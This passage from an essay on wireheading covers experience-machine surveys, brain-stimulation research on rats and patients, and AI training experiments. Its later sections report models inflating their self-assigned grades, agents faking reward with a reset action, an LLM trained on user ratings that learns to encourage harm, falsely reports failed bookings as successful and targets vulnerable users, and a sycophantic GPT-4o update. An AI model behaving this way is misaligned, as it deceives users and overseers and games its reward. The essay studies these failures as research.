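| The machine might break down | No | Not if it is in fact reliable |
| "I have responsibilities to others" | No | Yes |
| I would lose the friends I have | Only if simulated friends wouldn't do | Yes |
| I don't like change | No | Yes, unless I would drop the objection on reflection |
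| I want to do things, not just feel that I do them | Yes | Yes |

The totals depend heavily on how researchers treat refusals that rest on mistaken reasons. Of the 79 students who read Nozick's own text, 66 refused. Weijers classed about 34 per cent of these refusals as ignoring the terms of the story and 10 per cent as adding frightening details, or roughly 29 refusals. If we leave those students out, 37 of the remaining 50, or 74 per cent, still refused. But if all 29 would have accepted had they taken the story as written, 53 per cent of the whole group would have plugged in. The classification is also debatable, because it counts duties to other people as a failure of imagination. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy criticizes it for treating dislike of the machine's unnaturalness in the same way, although that is close to one of Nozick's own reasons.

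A questionnaire can't settle Wei Dai's question of whether people who refuse bliss would still refuse it if they knew how it felt. Weijers has people read stories in which they have already tried it and found it vastly more enjoyable, but reading a story doesn't give them the memory. Smith doubts that people filling in a form can get into the state of mind of someone who really faces such a choice. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that they may judge better because they are calm. Calm does seem likely to help them set aside fear of the tank, but less likely to help them judge a pleasure they have never felt.

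The surveys also gave respondents no way to answer that they didn't know, as Stevenson (2018) points out in *Experience Machines, Conflicting Intuitions and the Bipartite Characterization of Well-being*. A 55 to 45 split could therefore come from two groups with firm and opposite values, or from a hundred people who were all unsure. Most of the respondents were also students or American online workers. A contributor to Daily Nous' *Philosophical Intuitions and Demographic Differences* argues that philosophical intuitions are surprisingly similar across cultures and ages, but that is a general claim, and it would be unwise to use it as the basis for a decision about everyone on Earth.

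### What a designer can infer

Between 58 and 84 per cent of people refused the experience machine when researchers offered it to them alone, with their families remaining outside. When the machine and reality offered equal pleasure, nine in ten chose reality. If an AI's designers give it a utility function that puts no weight on reality or existing relationships, that function therefore misrepresents what most of these people say they want.

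The strength of the preference is much less stable. Between 10 and 87 per cent of people accepted the machine, depending on the story, so a designer has no basis for setting an exact exchange rate between pleasure and reality. The surveys also don't support a rule that reality outranks any amount of pleasure, since many people gave up reality for a good enough life.

The surveys give strong grounds for not imposing the machine on anyone. Even among the workers whose families had all gone, about a third refused. If the same share of the world's eight billion people refused, an AI that plugged everybody in would override more than 2.5 billion people. The respondents were also judging a varied life full of apparent friends, which is more attractive than lying still in bliss. None of the surveys asked whether an AI should decide for everybody.

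An AI that respects people's wishes would also need a reason to stop the minority who would choose the machine. But before it lets someone in, it should find out why she wants to enter. If she is depressed, in pain or lonely, she may want the machine only because her life is bad, and she might prefer treatment or company if the AI could provide them. Nozick's version suggests a safeguard, because its users come out every two years and choose again. A user who believes her simulated life is real can't ask to leave it, so the AI would have to schedule the exits in advance.

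Voluntary entry could still harm people who want to stay outside. Weijers's workers were much more willing to plug in once their families had gone. If an AI offered the machine to everyone, the most willing would enter first, and each departure would give someone else less reason to stay. Nearly everyone might end up inside by choice, including people who would have preferred that nobody had left. An AI that respects preferences would have to consider that loss before making the offer.

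## What brain stimulation does to animals and people

Since the 1950s, experimenters have put electrodes into the brains of animals and a small number of people, and have often let them switch on the current themselves. The results give good reason to doubt that a creature that keeps pressing the switch must be enjoying it, which many writers on wireheading take for granted.

### The rats that pressed for current

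James Olds discovered the effect at McGill University in Montreal. According to Norgren (2015), in *James Olds and Pleasure in the Brain*, Olds was new to brain surgery, and the electrode in his first rat landed much further forward than he intended. The rat kept returning to the part of the table where he had last switched on the current. In Olds's own account, quoted in Thompson's memoir *James Olds* (1999), he then deprived the rat of food for a day and put it in a T-shaped maze with mash at both ends. The rat received current halfway down the right arm and always stopped there, without going on to the food.

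Olds and Milner (1954), in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions*, tested the effect with a lever, using a procedure described in NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954*. For three hours, each press sent current into the rat's brain. For the next 30 minutes, pressing had no effect. The experimenters recorded the share of 30-second intervals in which the rat pressed at least once. The period without current was the control, since a merely restless rat would press about as often in both periods.

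SimpleStudy's revision notes, *Olds & Milner (1954) Positive Reinforcement Produced by Electrical Stimulation*, give the results for 15 rats. The four with electrodes in the septal area, near the front of the brain, responded in 75 to 92 per cent of the intervals with current and 6 to 21 per cent of those without. A rat with an electrode in the hippocampus responded about equally in both periods, and three rats with electrodes elsewhere didn't respond at all while the current was on. Most sites were tested in only one or two rats, so the experiment showed that stimulation reinforced behaviour at some sites but couldn't map them.

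In *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*, Olds (1958) reports placing 76 electrodes more or less at random in rats' brains. Rats sought the current at 36 of them, avoided it at 11, and did neither at 29. When the pedal delivered no current, a rat still pressed it about 25 times in the first hour, because the pedal was in front of the only opening in the box, and five times an hour or less after that. When it delivered current, the rate depended heavily on the electrode's location.

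| Electrode site | Presses per hour |
|---|---|
| Part of the midbrain | up to 7,000 |
| Back of the hypothalamus | about 5,000 |
| Front of the hypothalamus | 400 to 1,100 |
| Preoptic area, just in front of the hypothalamus | up to about 3,000 |
| Front of the forebrain | about 200 |

Each press gave at most half a second of current, so a rat had to let go and press again to get more.

Olds made hungry rats run a maze to reach the pedal, to test whether they were seeking the current or whether it simply made their legs twitch or set off a compulsion. On the first day, their first run took over 100 seconds on average. By the fourth day, the first run of the day took 12. They had received no current since the day before, so they must have remembered where it was and gone to get it. Other rats had to cross an electrified grid, and they endured much more pain in their feet for the current than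 rats that had gone a day without food would endure for a meal.

### Whether the rats starved

Olds reported that one rat with an electrode in the hypothalamus pressed a lever more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and started again at the same rate. He didn't report that the rats pressed until they starved to death, as the popular version of the story says. Rats with electrodes in the forebrain behaved differently. One that pressed 1,000 times in a daily one-hour session also pressed only 1,000 times when it had the whole day, as if it had had enough.

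The starvation story comes more from experiments like that of Routtenberg and Lindy (1965), in *Effects of the availability of rewarding septal and hypothalamic stimulation*. For one hour a day, their rats could press one lever for food or another for current, and they got no food at any other time. Some of those with electrodes in the hypothalamus spent so much of the hour on the current that they ate too little to survive. A rat that spends 40 minutes on the current has 20 minutes left to eat if food is available for an hour a day, but more than 23 hours if food is always available. So the experiment shows how strongly a rat prefers the current when it can't have both, but not that it would starve if it could eat at any time.

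*Feasibility and Safety of Continuous and Chronic Bilateral Deep Brain Stimulation* claims to refute the idea that the drive for stimulation overrides the need to eat, but its rats never had to choose between pressing a lever for stimulation and eating. Whatever they did, they received continuous current for up to six weeks in the medial forebrain bundle, a tract of nerve fibres that runs through the hypothalamus. Their weight fell at first, but stabilized within three weeks and then rose. This shows that the current doesn't destroy a rat's appetite.

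An AI that wireheaded people could feed them through a tube, so whether they would enjoy the stimulation matters more than the risk of starvation. People, unlike rats, can say how it feels.

### Robert Heath's patients

Robert Heath, a psychiatrist at Tulane University, began putting electrodes into patients' brains in the early 1950s. *When "altering brain function" becomes "mind control"* describes an experiment his group published in 1963. They implanted electrodes in eight structures in a 35-year-old man's brain and gave him a lever and a button, each of which switched on one electrode. As he used them, the researchers changed which electrode each one controlled. They had copied the design from animal experiments, in which researchers could steer behaviour by stimulating parts of the brain to reward or punish the animal.

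In another 1963 paper, Heath described a man with epilepsy, known as B-10, who had several buttons to choose from. He most often pressed the one connected to his thalamus, though it made him irritable and another button felt more pleasant. He said it brought him close to recalling a memory, and he kept pressing it in the hope that he would.

Heath's best-known patient is B-19, a 24-year-old gay man. proto.life's *The shocking thing about the brain* (2018) recounts how Heath tried to change B-19's sexual orientation by stimulating supposed pleasure sites while B-19 watched pornography and spent time with a prostitute. Scientific American's *Bizarre Brain-Implant Experiment Sought to “Cure” Homosexuality* identifies two papers on the case, both from 1972. Heath wrote that B-19 pressed his button as many as 1,500 times in a three-hour session, about once every seven seconds, and protested when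 the staff disconnected him. B-19 reported pleasure and warmth, but also sexual arousal and a compulsion to masturbate. He seems to have felt some pleasure, but his pressing doesn't show how much, because he also felt an urge that the button didn't satisfy.

Most patients stimulated themselves less persistently. Heath later told interviewers that people with portable stimulators didn't use them constantly if they felt well, and that the current had a large effect only when they were depressed.

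Heath's work was unethical in ways that also weaken it as evidence. He was trying to remove B-19's homosexuality, which wasn't an illness. According to proto.life, he also tested LSD and another drug, bulbocapnine, on African-American prisoners without their knowledge, allegedly for the CIA. *The Tulane electrical brain stimulation program* (Baumeister, 2000) reports that nearly all accounts of the Tulane research praised it for almost 20 years, and that sharp public criticism began only in the early 1970s. The patients were few and mostly very ill, and they depended on a doctor who hoped for a particular result. Some may have reported pleasure because they thought he wanted to hear it.

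### Two later patients

In 1986 Russell Portenoy and colleagues described a woman with an electrode in her thalamus to relieve chronic pain. The electrode could also produce erotic sensations. At her worst she stimulated herself all day, neglected her family and her hygiene, and developed a sore on the finger she used to turn the dial. At times she begged her family to keep the device from her, then soon demanded it back. Her pleas are evidence that she also wanted to be free of the stimulation. An AI that considered only her use of the dial would miss this and conclude that she wanted the stimulation more than anything else.

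In 2012, Matthis Synofzik, Thomas Schlaepfer and Joseph Fins discussed a man who asked for stronger brain stimulation than his doctors thought right. They were treating his obsessive-compulsive disorder and anxiety with electrodes in the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in reward, and stronger current made him happier. He based his request on how he felt, so his case is better evidence of pleasure than a count of presses would be. But he was asking to be happier in the life he already had, which is closer to David Pearce's proposal to raise people's moods than to permanent bliss.

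### Wanting without liking

Reinforcement by brain stimulation means only that the animal repeats whatever brought the current. But when Olds made his discovery, Norgren writes, psychologists used "reinforcement" to mean reward, and "reward" to mean pleasure. Barbara (2019), in *Olds et Milner*, notes that The Montreal Gazette announced the discovery of the brain's pleasure area in 1954. *Optical Intracranial Self-Stimulation (oICSS)*, a review from 2024, still defines the reward from brain stimulation as a pleasurable experience.

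Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson, psychologists at the University of Michigan, argue that wanting a reward and liking it are separable processes. Wanting is the pull that the reward, or a cue for it, exerts on behaviour, and liking is the pleasure the reward gives when it comes. The two usually occur together, so it is easy to mistake one for the other.

Researchers can measure wanting by how hard an animal works for a reward, but liking is harder to measure. One common method, as *Reward Processing under Chronic Pain from the Perspective of “Liking” and “Wanting”* explains, is to see how much sweetened water an animal drinks, but an animal may also drink more because it wants more. Berridge's method avoids this problem by running a little liquid through a tube into a rat's mouth, so the rat doesn't have to seek it. The experimenter films the rat and counts its facial reactions. Rats lick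 their lips at sugar and gape at something bitter, and human babies make similar faces.

Robinson and Berridge used a toxin to destroy nearly all the dopamine in the reward areas of rats' brains. The rats stopped eating and would have starved without tube feeding, yet they licked their lips at sugar, a sign of liking it, as much as before. Mice with unusually high dopamine levels worked harder for a sweet reward but showed no more signs of liking it. To increase the lip-licking, researchers had to inject opioid drugs into a few very small areas, such as one inside the nucleus accumbens.

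Olds had noticed that the current often made rats eat more at the same sites where they pressed fastest. *Identical "feeding" and "rewarding" systems in the lateral hypothalamus of rats* (1962) confirmed that every animal that ate when stimulated there also pressed at a high rate. If the current felt like the satisfaction of a good meal, the rats should have eaten less. In 1991 Berridge and Elliot Valenstein gave rats sugar while stimulating sites that made them eat. The rats' faces showed no more liking than usual and, if anything, more disgust. The current apparently made them want food without making it taste better.

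That experiment measured how the rats reacted to sugar, so the current might still have felt good. An older finding hints that it did. Norgren recalls that in 1936 Erna and Frederic Gibbs stimulated more than 400 sites in cats' brains and got purring from only three, all in the region where Olds later found the highest rates of pressing in rats. But cats also purr when they are hurt. Facial reactions have a similar weakness, since rats still make them after surgeons cut the brainstem off from the rest of the brain. They are better evidence of pleasure than pressing is, but they can't prove that the rat consciously feels any.

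Newer techniques that use light to switch on chosen groups of neurons have strengthened the evidence that wanting and liking are separate. *Encoding and context-dependent control of reward consumption within the central nucleus*, a 2024 study of the amygdala, reports that rats repeatedly licked an empty bottle because each lick switched on a laser that activated neurons there. In 2020, Shelley Warlow, Berridge and a colleague activated neurons in the same area whenever rats touched a rod that gave them a painful shock. Many of the rats kept going back to touch it, though it is hard to believe they liked the shock. In a review published in 2025, Robinson and Berridge still hold that addiction can greatly increase wanting while liking stays the same or falls.

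### Reading value off behaviour

Designers often have an AI infer what is good for people from what they choose. In a common model of choice, the odds that somebody picks $A$ over $B$ are

$$\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = e^{V(A)-V(B)},$$

where $V$ is the value of each option to her. An AI can observe the choices and work backwards to the values. But if wanting drives the choices, the AI is really measuring $W = L + c$, where $L$ is how much she likes the option and $c$ is any extra pull it has.

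Suppose a good meal has $L=6$ and $c=0$, while a wire in the wrong part of the brain has $L=2$ and $c=7$. Wanting is then 6 for the meal and 9 for the wire, so she will choose the wire about 20 times as often. The AI concludes that the wire is 3 units better, although it gives her 4 units less pleasure. Because her choices depend only on the sum of $L$ and $c$, watching her for longer makes the AI more confident in the wrong answer.

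If such an AI ranked the wire first, its function would be mis-specified even by the standard of a hedonist, who thinks pleasure is the only good. An AI that ranked B-10's buttons by how often he pressed them, for example, would have chosen the one that made him irritable over one he found more pleasant. An AI whose designers mistook dopamine for pleasure could go wrong in the same way. It could fill the world with endlessly craving minds, which should horrify a hedonist as much as anyone.

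| What the function scores | What it could rank first | Is that an error for a hedonist? |
|---|---|---|
| How hard people work for a state | Strong craving with little pleasure | Yes |
| Dopamine, mistaken for pleasure | Strong craving with little pleasure | Yes |
| Requests for more, made while the current is on | Craving, pleasure or both | Yes, if some alternative would give more pleasure |
| Pleasure itself, measured accurately | Great pleasure, whether or not anyone wants it | No |

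The rats in the last row, which enjoyed sugar but wouldn't cross the cage to get it, show that liking can also occur without wanting. An AI that measured pleasure accurately could therefore put a woman in a state that she enjoyed intensely but had no desire to enter or prolong. A hedonist wouldn't count that as a mistake, but by the standard of preference satisfaction it does nothing for her, because feeling bliss hasn't made her want it. An AI would have to change both her pleasure and her wants to produce the contented wirehead of the earlier examples, who wants only bliss and gets it.

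Designers could try to separate craving from pleasure by asking people to judge the stimulation when the current is off. In the account Thompson quotes, a rat whose current had stopped pressed the lever about seven times and went to sleep, and a single free shock set it pressing again. *Dopamine and Beyond*, a 2022 review, calls this the "priming effect", in which recent stimulation strengthens the drive for more. So a request made just after stimulation may result in large part from that stimulation. But waiting isn't a complete safeguard, because the rats in Olds's maze ran straight to the pedal after a night without current, and Portenoy's patient demanded her device back after her family had taken it away.

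## Experiments and observations on AI systems

Developers train most current AI systems by scoring their outputs and strengthening whatever produced the high scores. If a system can set its own score, training may teach it to raise the score instead of doing its task. If the score comes from users, training may teach the system to win their approval in ways they would object to if they understood what it was doing. Researchers have produced examples of both, mostly on a small scale.

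### Models that grade their own work

Language models increasingly assess their own answers as part of their training. Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, tested what happens if that assessment also sets the model's reward. They trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to do single-digit sums, to judge whether a film review was positive, and to summarize a news article in one sentence. Each run lasted 500 rounds under one of three conditions:

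- in the control condition, an outside check of the answer set the reward;
- in the "honest" condition, the model also graded its own answer from 0 to 1, but the outside check still set the reward;
- in the "selfgrade" condition, the model's grade was the reward.

In the selfgrade condition, a model always gets the highest reward by giving itself a 1. If an honest grade would be at most $r < 1$, grading honestly lowers its reward by at least $1-r$ each round. As expected, when Llama was trained to summarize articles in this condition, its reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy was about 0.05. In the control condition, both were about 0.20.

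The models graded themselves in both the honest and the selfgrade conditions, so the difference between the two shows the effect of tying the grade to the reward. On summaries, the average grade exceeded accuracy by about 0.92 in the selfgrade condition and by about 0.55 in the honest condition, where the grade did not affect the reward. Tying the grade to the reward therefore accounts for roughly 0.37 of the 0.92 gap. Some of the rest may come from the measure of accuracy, which counts the words and phrases that a summary shares with a reference summary, so a good summary in different words would get a low score. On film reviews, where the right answer is clear, the gap in the selfgrade condition was only about 0.20.

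The selfgrade reward ignores the summary, so a good summary and a bad one receive the same reward if both get the top grade. Training therefore neither encouraged nor discouraged good summaries, and the results don't show that these models preferred wireheading to working. Mistral still got 75 per cent of its arithmetic problems right while inflating its grades.

Africa and Ting conclude that separating the grade from the reward removes the immediate incentive to inflate the grade, at least in models of this size. They warn that the separation might not be enough for a model that can recognize that its grades also affect whether people trust or use it, but they didn't test such a model.

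### Agents that relieved their needs and left the task

Some researchers have proposed capping the rewards given to AI systems, because an agent should gain little from gaming a reward that can't exceed a fixed amount. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, tested this idea with simulated agents on a small grid. An agent had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. Reaching the goal earned a reward of up to 1, with more for getting there sooner.

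The agent also had three simulated "needs": to see new views, to pick things up and to open doors. Each was a number that started at 0.5, grew a little at every step, and fell when the relevant event happened. The agent's total "drive", $D$, was the sum of the squares of the three numbers, so it started at $3\times0.5^2=0.75$. Any fall in the drive earned an equal amount of reward, and any rise cost the same amount. Over an episode of $T$ steps, the rewards for relief add up to

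$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}(D_t-D_{t+1})=D_0-D_T\le 0.75,$$

because everything between the first drive and the last cancels out. An agent that never reaches the goal therefore can't earn more than 0.75, however often it relieves its needs.

Metoyer then gave some agents an extra action that set all three needs to zero. Across four versions of the experiment, 71 of 80 agents learned to reach the goal without this reset, but only 2 of 80 learned to do so with it. In a second task, all 20 agents succeeded without the reset and none with it.

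These agents weren't choosing the more rewarding option. Metoyer calculated what they could have earned on 200 layouts of the first grid. The best plan was to use the reset briefly and then do the task. On every layout, some route to the goal with one or two resets was worth at least 1.46 after discounting later rewards, while the trained agents earned about 0.7.

Most of the agents also did not press the reset compulsively, as Olds's rats had pressed their levers. They moved about almost at random, picking up the key in 73 to 92 per cent of episodes but opening the door in only 14 to 17 per cent. In one version they used the reset on about 6 per cent of steps, compared with 14 per cent for an agent choosing at random among its seven actions. This was still enough to keep their needs low, because the needs grew slowly.

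Metoyer suggests an explanation but didn't test it. An agent that acts at random will hit the reset often enough to collect nearly all the relief available. It can then learn that something better exists only from its rare arrivals at the goal, and the frequent small rewards for relief may obscure that signal. The training records fit this explanation. Nearly all the agents reached the goal at some point, but of the 77 that reached it and later failed, only 7 had partly learned the task first. Most of them never learned the task, so they can't have given it up for the reset.

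The relief signal helped as long as the agents couldn't fake it. When rewarded only for reaching the goal, 11 of 20 agents learned the first task. Adding the relief signal raised this to 20, but also adding the reset, which let agents fake the signal, lowered it to 1. With a penalty of 0.01 for each use of the reset, 3 of 20 agents succeeded, and with a penalty of 0.1, all 20 did. Metoyer had predicted that only 3 would succeed at the higher penalty, and reports that 9 of the study's 23 hypotheses failed.

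The experiment used one learning algorithm and two simple tasks. The best plan was calculated after the results were known, and the calculation assumes that the agent knows the whole layout, whereas the real agents saw only a small area around them. But agents with the same limited view learned the task when they had no reset, so the limited view alone can't explain the failure.

### Learned habits and endorsed outcomes

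A trained system can do something like wireheading without having a utility function that ranks it highly, because its behaviour depends on what it happened to try during training and which behaviours training reinforced. To tell whether the reward function is at fault, researchers have to work out how that function scores the alternatives the system didn't take.

| Training set-up | What the reward function ranks highest | What the system usually did |
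|---|---|---|
| Summarizing model whose own grade is its reward | A top grade, whether the summary is good or bad | Gave itself high grades and summarized badly |
| Grid agent with a free reset | Reaching the goal, with one or two resets | Wandered about with its needs low |
| Grid agent with fast-growing needs and no reset | Reaching the goal | Kept picking up and dropping the key |
| Grid agent that pays 0.1 for each reset | Reaching the goal | Reached the goal |

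The agents that kept dropping the key are a particularly clear case of a bad habit. Picking it up again relieved one need, but the other two stayed close to their maximum. By Metoyer's calculation, these agents earned −0.94 on average, a very bad score under their own reward function, and none did as well as the best route to the goal on any layout.

The two faults call for different remedies. A better learning algorithm should help the grid agents by making them more likely to find the route that earns the most reward. But it would only make the self-grading model inflate its grades faster, since nothing earns more than a top grade. So whether or not a weak system appears to wirehead, its designers can't assume that a stronger one trained on the same reward would do the same.

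Neither experiment involved a system that maximizes an explicit utility function over states of the world, as the agents in the formal models do. Training used the reward function to adjust the networks, but the trained networks don't use it to evaluate outcomes before they act. Researchers could reasonably attribute a goal of high grades or low needs to such a system if it reached the same result by new means when they blocked the usual ones, but neither study tested this.

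### Training on simulated users' approval

An AI trained on users' ratings can't award itself a top score, but it can influence the people who rate it. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues studied this with simulated users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and gave its replies a thumbs up or a thumbs down. The researchers trained the model on these ratings, let it hold new conversations, and repeated the process.

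Researchers set up four kinds of conversation in which bad behaviour could earn good ratings, and the model learned it within a few rounds of training. When users hoped for encouragement to do something harmful, the model encouraged them. When they asked political questions, it agreed with even extreme views. When they wanted to book a ticket and the booking system failed, it told them the booking had succeeded or tried to talk them out of the trip. Users couldn't see the failure, so they rated the false report well.

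The fourth kind of conversation comes closest to hedonic hijacking. A user was unsure whether to try something harmful for the first time, such as smoking. In the simulation, users who went ahead enjoyed it and gave higher ratings to the rest of the conversation. Training led the model to leave out the drawbacks, and far more users went ahead. The model's score rose because it had steered users into a state where they were easier to please. Williams and colleagues admit that this set-up is unrealistic, since few people would rate a chatbot more highly for talking them into smoking.

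They also varied how many users gave such ratings. When only 2 per cent of the users in the therapy-like conversations would reward harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognize those users from their descriptions and encouraged only them, while giving the other 98 per cent suitable advice. The problem would hardly show up in an average over all users, and standard tests for flattery and toxic language found no difference between this model and the original.

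The remedies helped less than the researchers expected. Adding safety examples to the training data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made up three-quarters of the data, but it improved the model's scores on the standard tests. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data stopped the false reports of successful bookings, but the first model then learned to discourage people from booking, which is harder to detect.

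When the researchers had the model write out its reasoning before replying, the reasoning almost always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's wellbeing. This written reasoning may not reflect how a model arrives at its answer. At the least, an AI's claim to be acting for someone's good is weak evidence that it is doing so.

These conversations lasted only one or two exchanges. Carroll and colleagues' theory of changing preferences implies that an AI that optimizes satisfaction over a longer period can gain more by changing what people want. Williams and colleagues tried training over as many as ten exchanges and found no significant increase in harm, but the training was unstable, so the result is a poor test of the theory. They did not experiment on real users because of the cost and the ethical problems.

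### The withdrawal of a GPT-4o update

Less than a year later, a much milder version of the problem reached real users. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it on 28 April. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time.

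OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the sycophancy to several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable replies. The company believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It calls this an early assessment and gives no figures for how much each change contributed.

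OpenAI's automatic evaluations of the update generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it because of the users' positive response, and later said this was the wrong decision.

The update was therefore an improvement by the trial's measure of satisfaction. The company judged it a failure by its Model Spec, a published document that describes how its models should behave and already discouraged flattery. Because this standard existed before the update, the charge that the training rewarded the wrong thing isn't circular. But it shows a conflict with the designers' intentions, which may differ from what users want. The company says it acted partly because of user feedback, but doesn't say how many users objected.

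In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help with flattery that users get tired of, but not if a model changed users so that they came to like, and kept liking, something they had once objected to.

### Flattering advice

Two experiments later measured people's approval of flattering AI separately from its effect on their intentions. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, first checked how common flattery was. They gave 11 language models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. Readers had decided that the writer was in the wrong in every case, but on average the models said the writer was not at fault in 51 per cent of cases.

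In the first experiment, 804 people imagined they had written such a post and read either a reply that took their side or one that agreed with the Reddit readers. In the second, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o over eight rounds. The table shows ratings from people who got the flattering AI, compared with ratings from people who got the other one.

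| | Imagined dispute | Their own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | 62% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to apologize or make amends | 28% lower | 10% lower |
| Rating of the AI's answers | 9% higher | 9% higher |
| Willingness to use the AI again | 13% higher | 13% higher |

Training on these people's ratings would favour the flattering AI. It is less clear whether flattery made them worse off, especially in the second experiment. The people there described conflicts in which either side might have been right, and those who behaved well may have had nothing to apologize for. The researchers had also instructed the other AI to treat the person's actions as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. Some of the difference may therefore come from people giving way to criticism, and a neutral AI would have made a better comparison.

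The study does suggest that people can't easily tell when an AI is flattering them. Participants described the flattering AI as objective or fair about as often as the critical one. People who ask for advice often want an outside opinion, so those who got flattery may have been like Fred, who asked for the wrong box. If so, their high ratings conflict with what they wanted. Cheng and colleagues didn't test this directly by asking participants to rate the AI again after explaining the experiment, but they suggest that people might like such an AI less once they know it is flattering them.

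### Companions that people like less and miss more

Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *The Arc of Artificial Romance*, used diaries and interviews to follow 16 young adults who had romantic relationships with AI companions. The participants reported feeling better, having fewer symptoms of mental illness and learning social skills. They also said the relationship felt like a drug they couldn't give up, and that they had become less interested in romance with people.

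These participants seem to have gained, judged by what they want now. But the loss of interest might be a serious harm by the standards of someone who had hoped for a human partner, much as it would be for Arneson if he took the pill that made him abandon his spouse. The study had 16 participants and no comparison group, so it can't show that the companions caused either change.

A much larger experiment measured how pleasant people found an AI and how attached they became to it. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) made five versions of the model Llama-3.1-70B by adjusting its internal activity. The warmest joked, claimed to have feelings and showed an interest in the user, while the coldest was formal and distant. The researchers randomly assigned each of 2,028 British adults to one version,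 which they talked to for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

At first, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session the advantage shrank to 4 points, because people came to like the warm versions less and the cold ones more than they had at first. If the trend had continued, the advantage would have disappeared after about 11 more sessions. Developers commonly train models on ratings of single conversations, and those ratings would overestimate how much people will enjoy a warm AI later on.

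Attachment, by contrast, grew. Participants reported more sadness over the weeks when their conversations ended, and the increase was steeper with the warm versions. By the end of the month, people who had used a warm version were also about 6 points out of 100 keener to seek AI companionship in future. A single conversation had no such effect a month later. Kirk and colleagues interpret this as the separation of liking from wanting that psychologists have described in addiction.

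The warm versions improved people's mood for a while after each conversation, but this benefit also faded. After four weeks, the researchers found no difference between users of the warm and cold versions in emotional health, loneliness or social connection. For emotional health, they could rule out an average effect larger than about a twentieth of a standard deviation in either direction. People finished the month wanting more AI companionship, although it had brought them no measurable lasting benefit.

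It is harder to tell whether participants had come to crave the AI. Sadness at the end of a conversation is only a rough measure of wanting, since people also feel sad when something good for them ends. Much of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when participants were about to lose access. The schedule was also fixed, so nobody could show a craving by using the AI for hours.

Kirk and colleagues report that 23 per cent of participants showed signs of dependency, meaning they liked the AI less over time but wanted it more. But about a quarter would have fallen into this group if liking and wanting had each gone up or down at random. The comparison between randomly assigned versions is better evidence. About one more person showed the pattern for every 23 who used a warm version instead of a cold one, and about one more for every 11 who also talked about their emotions instead of politics.

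People found a moderately warm version the most appealing and became most attached to it, while the warmest version put some of them off. The researchers estimated that the typical model released in 2025 was slightly less warm than the version with the largest effect. A developer who increased warmth to raise users' ratings could therefore unintentionally increase their attachment too.

These studies give evidence that an AI can earn high ratings, and make people want more of it, without doing them any measurable good. The participants were not wireheaded, though. Their pleasure came from conversations, which changed their moods and intentions modestly and left them free to do other things for the rest of the day. None of the studies tested which AI people would choose after learning how each one had affected them.
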